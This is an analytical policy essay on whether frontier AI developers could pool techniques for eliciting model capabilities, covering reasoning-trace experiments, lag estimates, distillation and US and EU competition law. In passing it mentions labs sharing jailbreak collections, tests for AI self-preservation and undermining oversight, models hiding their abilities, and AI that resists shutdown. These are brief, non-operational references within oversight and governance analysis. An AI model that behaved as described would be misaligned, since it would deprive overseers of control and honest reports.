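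One possible reason for the gap is that strong models leave out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces from twelve open models. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of each trace and checked whether the small models could finish the problem. Traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, were among the least helpful.

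But the overall pattern is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek R1 tied for third in accuracy, yet their traces came first and third in helpfulness. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.35, which could easily be chance with only twelve models. The small models also read the traces rather than training on them. R1's traces were among the easiest to use, so their style probably isn't the main reason they helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so little.

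A simpler explanation is that a trace shows a student model how to combine steps it must already be able to do. A few dozen examples can get a model to check its work or try a second approach, but they can't teach it all the algebra those habits depend on. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) offers some support for this. With small amounts of training data, small models learned more from easier programming questions than from harder ones. It made no difference whether the answers in the training data were correct, which suggests the models were learning a way of working more than facts.

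The choice of examples could therefore decide who benefits from a pool. Leaders would want traces for problems that are hard for their own models, but those traces might be of little help to a follower with a small model. Traces for easier problems would help that follower more, but they would add almost nothing to a leader's model.

### What a shared recipe is worth to a follower

A follower with a strong base model that it hasn't yet trained to reason could gain a great deal from a shared recipe, but one with a weak base model could gain less than the leader does. Suppose the recipe is equivalent to ten times the training compute for the leader, in line with Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training, but only twice the compute for the follower. If the leader starts with five times the follower's effective compute, its advantage grows to 25 times. If both developers' effective compute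 grows fivefold a year, the follower's lag rises from one year to two.

But leading developers already train their models to reason. If the leader in this example had been using the recipe all along, the follower's twofold gain would cut the lag to about seven months. A recipe that works badly on weak models can still help followers most if they are the only ones who lack it.

These experiments used small open models, so their results may not apply to real companies. A company that competes with OpenAI or Google has a far larger model than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen that R1's traces failed to help. Its model has probably passed the point at which such a recipe starts to work, and very likely has for school and competition mathematics.

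But this point depends on the task. Mao and colleagues found that training a partly pretrained OLMo-2 with correct rewards brought it to 97.5% on questions that required looking up and combining invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. Similarly, a follower's large model could be ready for such training in mathematics but not on a week-long research project that a leader's model can nearly manage. That is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments compared models near the frontier. The results from mathematics may also overstate the general benefit, because *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning training produced large gains in mathematics but small ones on general multiple-choice questions.

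A follower with a weak base model can also switch to a stronger one. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek R1 are free to download, so a small team could repeat the 29-trace experiment without pretraining anything or joining a pool. The recipe would be hard to keep secret because it uses so little data. Roytburg and colleagues found that R1 and similar models wrote around 4,000 tokens per trace, so 29 traces would be about as long as a novel.

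Shao and colleagues found that models that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved very little with nearly any reward, so further fine-tuning may bring out little more from a finished reasoning model. The follower would do better to download a version that the developer had not yet trained to reason, if one has been released.

It would also need a recipe that suits that model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the program checking the answers misjudged 40% of them. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were wrong. A pool that developed its recipe on a model as tolerant of wrong verdicts as Qwen might miss a fault that would ruin another member's training run. Testing the recipe on several members' models first, as a pool could do with harness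 edits, would catch many such faults and show each member whether its own model was ready to benefit.

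## What rivals share already and what followers obtain without them

A follower outside any pool still learns a lot from its rivals. Leading developers publish some of their methods, give away some of their software and sell access to their models, and competitors study all of it. A pool's value to a follower depends on what the pool adds to these sources.

### What the leading developers exchange

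The leaders share mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the Forum still had those six members in June 2026. Neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up or smaller developer belongs, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Other conditions, listed in the Forum's *Membership*, include publishing guidelines for managing risks, having a safety review that can delay or suspend a release, and helping to fund the Forum for at least three years. Rich followers can meet these conditions easily. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all belong, although their own models have generally trailed those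 of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A pool run through the Forum would therefore include some followers, but not the smallest and poorest, which would find the conditions difficult to meet.

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement that lets them share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Only members receive this information.

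By February 2026, rival developers had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, so these rivals already share one kind of elicitation technique, though it is the kind with the least commercial value. Neither the announcement nor the update mentions sharing harnesses or fine-tuning recipes.

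Some of that know-how may pass between members anyway. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous capability might have to explain how its testers brought it out, and the Forum regularly gathers biosafety experts to discuss how to test models. But the Forum doesn't publish what members tell each other, so this is a guess.

The Frontier Model Forum's published guidance on elicitation is general. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to work closely with the staff who fine-tune the model, to keep versions that refuse less, and to distinguish a bad prompt or a broken tool from a real limit on what the model can do. It also recommends a safety margin for techniques that appear after a model's release. A follower could use this as a checklist but would still have to write its own prompts and harness. None of the 18 issue briefs and five technical reports listed in the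 Forum's *Publications* has elicitation in its title.

The Frontier Model Forum has done more to share tests. A fund it manages paid for 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories, and safety teams, regulators and academics can use them. Without good test tasks, a developer can't tell whether a change to its harness has helped. The Forum has also worked out which results from biological tests members should publish, show only to trusted experts or keep to themselves, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Developers pooling elicitation techniques could sort them in much the same way.

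Competition law has made the Forum's members cautious even about defending themselves together. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect rivals copying their models. Two months later, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that members had been careful even in discussing how to identify such copying, and had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If lawyers are nervous about those discussions, they are unlikely to have let engineers share the techniques that make their products better.

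### The 2025 joint evaluation

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

Most of the tests in the pilot exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI measured what the models tended to do, not the most they could do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. They also covered one set of capabilities, those a model would need to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The companies switched off some of the safeguards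 that normally surround the models.

This falls short of pooling elicitation techniques. A company can run its tests on a rival's model without handing over its harness or learning how the rival gets the best performance from that model. Anyone else could already buy access to the same models, though not with safeguards removed. Felstead suggests that the companies may have tested only released models because working on unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. Joint testing before release would reveal more, because testers would have to discuss what a new model needs to perform well.

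The companies may since have begun to work more closely. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disclosed safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit reported that he did not think the talks required an exemption from competition law and that he compared them to airlines helping each other with safety. He didn't describe what the companies were exchanging, so the talks are not evidence that they have shared elicitation know-how.

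### Software that anyone can use

Leaders have shared software more freely when it works better if everybody uses it. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation. Its first projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business joined as leading members.

Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Connecting ten harnesses to a hundred tools would take up to 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 110 implementations with one, because each harness and each tool has to support it only once. Developers had published more than 10,000 servers, the programs that make tools available through the protocol, by the time Anthropic donated it (Linux Foundation, 2025).

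A shared protocol for connecting tools probably helps a small developer more than a large one. If every AI company had its own way of connecting tools, toolmakers would build for the biggest companies first and might never get to the rest. A follower that supports the protocol can use tools that other people built for ChatGPT or Claude, but supporting it doesn't make the follower's model good at using them.

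Block contributed goose, a complete harness that runs on the user's own computer, to the Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for the file in which a software project gives instructions to AI coding agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent programs, including Google's Gemini CLI, had adopted it by December 2025. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counts 12,167 contributors to the Model Context Protocol from 2,438 organisations, and 2,235 contributors to goose from 461 organisations. The foundation has since announced 97 new members.

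OpenAI has also released the code of Codex CLI, its command-line coding harness. A follower can copy ideas from that code or run it with another model. Anthropic's Claude Code is more closely tied to Claude, but three Chinese followers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have published instructions for running their own models in it.

How much their models gain from this is uncertain. The two best experiments on moving a harness to another model suggest that it keeps between half and two thirds of its original benefit, but a commercial harness might keep more or less. Followers don't have to join a collaboration to get this benefit.

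Governments give away testing software too. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its framework for running tests on AI models, as open-source software in 2024. It includes ready-made tools and a basic agent harness, and it can run the same test on models from many developers. METR moved its own measurements to Inspect in January 2026. Shared software makes results easier to compare, since companies that score the same test differently can get different results from the same model. But a basic harness is only a starting point for finding the most a model can do.

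People with no connection to the leading developers also build harnesses. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that a cybercriminal had built one around an existing model and was using it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The criminal had no access to the newest models. This case and the published methods for tuning harnesses automatically suggest that keeping a pool closed would do little to stop outsiders from building a workable harness.

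### Copying through a model's answers

A follower can also learn from a leader's model by distilling it without permission. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Leaders object when competitors distill their models on a large scale, in breach of the terms under which those competitors bought access.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed such campaigns in 2026 and attributed them to Chinese companies. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House office concluded in April that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. His accusation doesn't establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable.

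Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, stresses that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not the safeguards around it. If the copy's developer releases its weights, anyone can run it without those safeguards. In a pool, by contrast, leaders could at least require members to test their models and protect what they learn.

Distillation can also give a follower the results of an elicitation technique without the technique itself. Suppose a leader finds a way to make its model check its work. The model's answers will often show that checking, and a follower's model trained on them may learn to do the same, even if the follower never finds out how the leader produced the behavior. Followers could therefore get part of the benefit of a technique through the leader's products, even if the technique stays secret within a closed pool.

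A student model can learn only so much from a stronger model's outputs, as training small Qwen models on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces showed. Much of a harness's value also comes from tools and memory outside the model. A follower can't get these by training on the model's answers, but can often get similar software elsewhere.

### How far behind the followers are

Meserole told the June hearing that the lag was shrinking, as you might expect if followers can already copy, download and read so much. He said foreign models used to match leading American ones after "let's say a 12 to 18 month gap", which had since fallen to four to six months, "something like that". He gave no method or dates for the comparison, and the figures are not in his written testimony.

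Epoch AI measures the lag more systematically, by combining many tests into a single scale of ability and tracking how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best models. It estimates that the average lag was about three months up to October 2025 and about four months in 2026. It also found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure that Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to a House committee.

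The two Epoch AI comparisons cover different groups of models. Open-weight models include American ones, such as Meta's Llama, which were sometimes closer to the frontier than any Chinese model. An average since 2023 also includes years when Chinese developers may have been further behind.

The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026, according to Just Security. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier.

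| Estimate | Models compared | Basis | Earlier lag | Latest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meserole | Leading foreign and American | Spoken estimate, no method given | 12 to 18 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and best available | Many tests on one scale | About 3 months | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese and American | Average since 2023 | Not separated | 7 months |
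| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months |
| IAPS | Chinese open-weight and American | Overall assessment | Not given | About 8 months |

Most of the recent figures for the lag fall between four and eight months. Meserole and the AI Security Institute describe it as shrinking, but Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are steady or slightly rising. A change from three months to four could easily come from the timing of one or two releases. I would give the AI Security Institute's trend more weight than Meserole's for cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's more weight than Meserole's for general ability.

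 His organisation represents companies that want more freedom to act together against distillation, and a fast-shrinking lead supports their case.

The gap in ability between leaders' and followers' models may have grown even though followers now reach each level sooner. IAPS cites a UK government assessment that the capabilities of frontier models now double every four months, down from every eight. If capabilities double every eight months, a leader is 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as a follower six to ten months behind. If they double every four months, a leader is 2 to 3.4 times as capable as a follower four to seven months behind. This calculation is rough because the doubling times and the lags may not measure the same thing.

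Someone worried about cyberattacks would care most about the lag in months, since that is how long defenders have before a capability becomes widely available, while a customer choosing between two models today would care more about the difference in ability. A pool could shorten the lag without making the follower's product more competitive, or the reverse.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which date they count from. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it to everyone in May, and an open-weight model matches it in October. The lag is five months counting from the release, though the leader had the model nine months earlier. Longer private testing can therefore make followers appear to be catching up even if they aren't developing models any faster.

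None of these estimates isolates the effect of distillation. Meserole said only that he didn't think the growth of distillation and the shrinking lag were unrelated. Over the same period, followers have also had access to published research, free software and better hardware, any of which could have helped. The estimates also leave out some followers. A European start-up with a closed model, for example, could be much further behind than the best Chinese open-weight developers.

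### What a closed pool would add

A member that is behind would benefit most from things that leaders don't publish and that a model's answers don't reveal, such as private test tasks, records of how a model failed, and notes on which harness changes didn't work. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones so that their colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. Most of the fixes predicted in the VERSE experiments failed, so sharing negative results could save a lot of time.

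The member would also get techniques earlier than outsiders. How much that is worth depends on how often the pool produces a technique, how long the technique stays private and how much progress it represents:

member's head start = techniques per month × months kept private × months of progress per technique.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool produces one useful technique every three months, that each is worth a month of progress, and that outsiders learn each one six months after members do. A member then always has two techniques that outsiders lack, so it is two months ahead of where it would be outside the pool. If outsiders learn each technique after only six weeks, the head start falls to two weeks. This calculation assumes that the techniques don't overlap. The experiments on combining them make that doubtful, so the real head start would probably be smaller.

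A two-month gain is large compared with a lag of four to eight months, but it is a gain over outsiders, not over the leaders in the pool. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could therefore increase their lead over smaller rivals without narrowing the gap with OpenAI.

A follower outside the pool would keep most of what it gets now. Anthropic and OpenAI would still have a commercial reason to give away common standards, because a protocol for connecting tools is worth more when more toolmakers support it. They have no such reason to publish their tuning records, so outsiders would lose little if members pooled them. Outsiders would lose more if members began privately sharing the kind of research they now publish.

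Outsiders might also gain indirectly from a pooled technique if members use it in their products, because competitors can study the products' outputs and perhaps distill them. A technique used only in safety tests would be much harder to obtain this way, so among the techniques the pool keeps private, those with the least commercial value would stay private longest.

The Forum plans a trial of sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models. SpaceXAI might qualify, but a small start-up probably wouldn't. The trial comes under the existing agreement on threats and vulnerabilities, so a participant might learn a rival's jailbreaks but nothing about how that rival builds its harness.

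## How competition law treats a research pool among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's members have been wary of competition law even when discussing how to defend themselves, and pooling elicitation techniques would go further than those discussions. But competition law has long treated joint research more leniently than most agreements between rivals, because joint research can bring customers better products sooner. How leniently it treats a pool depends partly on who can join and who gets the results, which also determine how much lagging developers gain.

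No court or competition authority is known to have ruled on a pool of elicitation techniques, so any account of how the existing rules apply to one is an inference.

### Joint research under American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons, so rivals who agreed on a minimum price for AI subscriptions would automatically break the law. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Courts would very probably apply the rule of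 reason to rivals who worked out together how to test a model.

The rule of reason gives companies little certainty in advance. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes these cases as expensive, slow and often unpredictable, even when an agreement is unlikely to hurt anyone. Businesses and individuals, rather than the government, bring most American antitrust suits, and a plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times its losses.

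Congress reduced these risks for researchers in 1984 and widened the law in 1993 to cover joint production. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Its definition of a venture includes experiments, the testing of basic engineering techniques, and "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". An elicitation pool would do all of these, whether its members shared old techniques or invented new ones. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover rivals who design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. He adds that the rule-of-reason provision applies to people "making or performing a contract", so an informal exchange between engineers might not qualify.

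A venture can also limit the damages it might have to pay. To do so, its members send the government a notice with their names and general aims within 90 days of signing their agreement, and the government publishes a summary. Anyone who later sues over activities described in the notice can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. Suppose a court finds that a pool illegally shut out a follower and cost it $50 million. The follower would collect about $50 million if the pool had filed the notice, and $150 million if it had not.

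Other developers can learn from the notice that the pool exists and who belongs to it, but not what its members have discovered. The Act doesn't require a venture to admit anyone or publish anything. Three leading developers could form a pool, keep every result to themselves and still qualify for the rule of reason and the lower damages. A court would consider the pool's effect on competition in research as well as in products. It could also consider worldwide capacity, so a strong Chinese follower might count in the leaders' favor.

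The Act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the venture reasonably needs them, and it generally doesn't protect terms that stop members from doing other research. Restrictions on the products that members sell may also lose protection.

This last condition could cause trouble for a pool whose members worry about proliferation. They might want to allow the shared techniques only for safety tests, which would restrict how members improve their products. The Act might permit this restriction for techniques the pool invents, because it lets ventures license their own trade secrets, perhaps for limited uses. For know-how that a leader already had, members might have to show that the restriction was reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the leader's secrets. It is hard to predict what a court would decide.

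### The European exemption

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it automatically exempts some joint research. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), which sets the current terms, presumes that research agreements do more good than harm when the companies have limited market power. When competitors work together to improve something they already sell, the exemption applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign the agreement.

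This limit makes it easier for followers to pool research with one another than with the companies that could teach them most. Suppose three leaders have 35%, 25% and 15% of the market, and three followers have 8%, 6% and 4%. The followers can pool their research under the exemption because their combined share is 18%. If they include even the smallest leader, the total rises to 33% and the exemption no longer applies.

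A pool of leaders would almost certainly exceed the limit. That wouldn't make the agreement automatically illegal, but the companies would have to assess its effects individually. The limit doesn't apply to research that isn't yet closely tied to a product. A study of why models sometimes hide their abilities might be exempt, but work on a better programming harness probably wouldn't be, since most of the leaders sell programming tools.

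The exemption also requires that all members have full access to the final results as soon as these are available, both for further research and for commercial use. This helps any follower in the pool, because a leader couldn't use the follower's engineers to develop a technique and then keep the finished version to itself. Members who contribute more may charge the others for access, but not so much that the price effectively keeps them out.

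Members who plan to use the results separately must also share any existing know-how without which the others couldn't use them. Suppose OpenAI and several lagging developers developed a technique that worked only in a system that preserves a model's reasoning between requests, as OpenAI's does. OpenAI would have to explain enough about its system for the others to use the technique, though it could keep its other methods secret.

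Under the European Commission's guidelines on the regulation, a rule against commercial use would be awkward in Europe too. Universities, research institutes and companies that sell research as a service may agree to use the results only for further research, but AI developers that sell products don't fall into any of these groups. They may divide the commercial uses among themselves, so that one member sells to hospitals and another to banks, but a ban on all commercial use would probably take a pool outside the exemption. A pool that spreads commercial know-how to all its members fits the exemption better than one that tries to limit that know-how to safety tests.

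European law may also treat sharing existing techniques differently from developing new ones. The exemption covers research that the members carry out together or that one pays another to do. Companies that only exchanged techniques they already knew might not qualify, and would then need an individual assessment whatever their market share. The American Act, by contrast, expressly mentions the exchange of research information.

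Lagging developers outside the pool get weaker protection. According to the guidelines, a research agreement can shut out other companies if a member has market power and the agreement contains exclusivity or non-compete terms. The Commission can withdraw the exemption if an agreement leaves outsiders with much less scope for their own research, or if its members refuse without good reason to license the results. But it would have to act case by case and show that the agreement harmed competition.

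The guidelines also describe a risk to competition between members of a pool, which can arise when a major company cooperates with a smaller one that is about to release a threatening product. Suppose a leader offers a place in a research pool to a follower that has nearly caught up. The follower may learn a great deal and still become a weaker competitor if it comes to depend on the leader's help or delays its own approach in favor of the joint one.

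### When joint research weakens competition

The best-known warning about joint research with a public purpose is a case against American carmakers. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had also agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on this equipment without charging one another. The defendants settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

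Free sharing of patents spreads inventions, as supporters of pools would want, but when every carmaker gets every invention at once, none gains an advantage by inventing something first. Suppose an elicitation technique costs $20 million to develop and would bring its inventor $50 million in extra profit if rivals didn't have it, but $10 million if they all did. A developer working alone would go ahead and earn $30 million after development costs. If it had promised to give the technique to its rivals, it would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't develop it.

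A pool can solve this problem by splitting the costs. If five members each pay $4 million to develop the technique together and each earn $10 million from it, each makes a profit of $6 million. A rule that members must share whatever they discover at their own expense could therefore reduce research, while a jointly funded project could increase it. But an inventor working alone would make $30 million, so a leader confident of finding the technique first might prefer to stay out.

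In 2021 the European Commission punished a more direct restriction. Five carmakers that were jointly developing components for an exhaust-cleaning system had agreed not to make it work better than the law required. The Commission treated the agreement as a cartel, even though the technical project was genuine.

Developers could do something similar with safety tests. The EU's code of practice for advanced models calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. If the leading developers pooled their methods and settled on one approved harness, they would largely determine what counted as the state of the art. Each could then stop improving its methods, knowing no rival would embarrass it by looking harder for dangerous abilities. To prevent this, a pool could leave its members free to develop and publish stronger methods. The European exemption already gives some protection, because an agreement loses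 the exemption if it keeps members from doing their own research in the same field after the joint work ends.

SEMATECH was a more encouraging American experiment. Fourteen US chipmakers set it up in 1987, with Defense Department funding, to improve chip manufacturing. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated in 1996 that membership had cut members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that the companies were no longer duplicating one another's research.

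That would be a real saving, and an elicitation pool could produce a similar one if several teams are now tuning similar harnesses. But you would also expect members to spend less if they had less reason to compete. The two explanations can't be told apart from spending figures, and Irwin and Klenow's comparison between members and outsiders doesn't show whether stronger or weaker members gained more.

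SEMATECH's members were also reluctant to share their manufacturing secrets. The consortium increasingly worked with the makers of chipmaking equipment instead, and chipmakers outside the consortium could buy that equipment too. Similarly, leading developers in an elicitation pool who didn't want to reveal their best harnesses might agree to improve shared testing software, which would help lagging developers outside the pool almost as much as members.

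### What American officials want

Under guidelines from 2000, the US competition agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful and said they would leave it alone if the companies together had no more than 20% of the market. They treated joint research the same way if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that these presumptions had no basis in the statutes, and offered no replacement.

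Felstead doubts that the old limits would have helped leading AI developers much. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pooled their elicitation research, Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies might be able to offer an alternative. But someone would have to decide whether a developer six months behind is a close substitute. The closer the followers come to the frontier, the easier it would be for the leaders to justify a pool without them.

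In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines and took comments until late April. ICLE proposed a 25% limit for research, as in Europe, and two years' grace for ventures that grow beyond it. It argues that companies invest too little in research because much of the benefit goes to others, through publications, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs. A joint venture lets the companies that will benefit share the cost.

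This argument fits elicitation quite well, since followers already learn a lot from leaders' papers, software and products without paying for the research. A pool could charge them for part of that research. Whether they would pay depends on how much sooner they would get the techniques by joining and how much they would miss if they stayed out.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asks the agencies to presume that AI research ventures help competition if they stick to research, testing and development before commercial release. He argues that shared testing tools could make it easier for new companies to enter the market. He would withhold this presumption from ventures that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason.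 For example, a pool might have a good technical reason to exclude a developer with poor security, but not to exclude one just because it was a promising competitor.

By September the debate had moved on to whether AI companies needed a complete exemption from competition law for their safety work. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to the legal commentary publisher Mondaq. A moat here is whatever protects an established company from challengers. If leading companies helped write strict rules and were also allowed to coordinate with one another, lagging ones could face higher costs and a united group of rivals.

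Ferguson objected to an exemption, not to joint research. As a commissioner in 2024, he called for guidance clear enough for companies to plan around. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any leading laboratory that had a concern, and Bloomberg reported that the department was considering new guidance.

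Woodward cited a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. In it, the agencies reassured companies that they could usually share technical details of attacks and defenses, which differ from information about prices, costs, customers and business plans. A jailbreak resembles these technical details because it reveals a weakness that other developers may need to fix. A harness is also technical, but it is part of a product's design. According to Mondaq's analysis, discussions of technical standards, model capabilities and release dates come closer to breaking the law.

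Engineers could easily cross that line without meaning to. To explain why a harness needs a particular kind of memory, they might have to describe what an unreleased model can do with it. A rival could then guess what product was coming and when. A pool could reduce this risk by demonstrating techniques on models already on sale, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint evaluation, but the results might be less useful for the newest models.

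In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about coordinated releases, so their answers apply only partly to joint research. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to a plan. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition.

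Another expert argued that agencies and courts shouldn't weigh a safety benefit against harm to competition, and that an earlier Supreme Court decision about a society of engineers arguably prevents them from doing so. This objection could apply to a pool as well. If the objection is right, the members of a pool that harmed competition couldn't defend it by showing that it made AI safer. They would have to show that it gave customers better or cheaper products, or made the market more competitive.

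A research pool's best legal defense could be that it helped lagging developers produce better models sooner, which is also the main objection of people who worry about proliferation.

### The Schiff and Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an exemption from competition law for companies that collaborate for a safety purpose. If their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. A summary from Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that distill American models, and lists Google among its supporters.

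The bill's text covers much more than distillation. Companies could share information and assistance about the possibility that an AI system might:

- fall into the hands of certain foreign adversaries, through theft, distillation or other means, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
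- disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health;
- make it substantially harder for people to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits an adversary.

Testing for these risks is one of the purposes the bill allows. The bill defines assistance to include software, data and staff, which means a developer could lend a rival its harness, test tasks or an engineer. So a pool that elicited hacking skills or knowledge of biological weapons from models seems eligible.

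The pool's members would have to act in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves another purpose, but the bill doesn't give a percentage. If engineers spent 95 hours on hacking tests and five on making the same harness cheaper for customers, a court would have to decide whether five hours was insubstantial.

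The harder problem is that the same hour's work can serve both purposes, and counting hours doesn't solve it. An engineer who stops a harness from losing track of a long hacking task has probably also made it better at programming. The bill's test is the purpose of an action, so a commercial benefit that the members foresaw but didn't seek might be acceptable. But an email from a product manager asking the pool to work on that feature first would be much harder to explain.

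The bill's wording is stricter than that of an earlier draft. Felstead quotes a 2025 proposal by the Law Reform Institute, which now supports the bill. That proposal would have protected anyone who shared information to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk, even if they also had other purposes. Felstead thought the proposal had considerable merit. The added word "exclusive" could determine whether sharing a technique with commercial value is protected.

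Under the bill, a company that receives information or assistance also loses the exemption unless it uses what it receives for a covered security purpose and has reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Every member of a pool would receive something, so every member would need these controls. A company that was sued would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption.

Followers would have no right to join an exempt pool or see its results. An excluded follower could still point out that the bill doesn't permit boycotts or attempts to monopolize a market, but only if it knew the pool existed. The sponsors' summary mentions notice to the Justice Department before any coordinated action, but the bill itself requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI development or use, so companies could share techniques without telling anyone.

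| | US research Act | EU research exemption | Schiff and Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Rule of reason, and lower damages after notice | Automatic exemption | Exemption as a defense in court |
| Limit on members' market share | None | 25% if they compete | None |
| Access to results | Members decide | All members | Members decide |
| Commercial use of results | Allowed, but a ban might cost members protection | Members must generally have access for it | Company must limit it |

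The bill is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the fear of proliferation. Even if companies share a technique for security reasons, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that both violates ordinary antitrust law and would probably increase AI security risks overall. That might apply to a pool that gave dangerous know-how to a lagging developer with poor security, but the government couldn't use this provision to stop a pool that did no harm to competition.

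### Keeping a technique inside the safety team

Whether a company could meet the bill's limits on other uses depends on what it receives. To keep its product team from copying pathogen prompts, test tasks or harness code, it can store the files on separate servers that the team can't access and record who opens them.

An idea is much harder to contain. The most valuable component of the harness that Lin and colleagues tuned was a set of notes with twelve fairly concrete lessons, most of which an engineer could remember after one reading. If the engineer later joined the product team, no access control would remove that knowledge. Someone who knows that a model does better when it can keep its reasoning between requests will find it hard to ignore that when designing a product.

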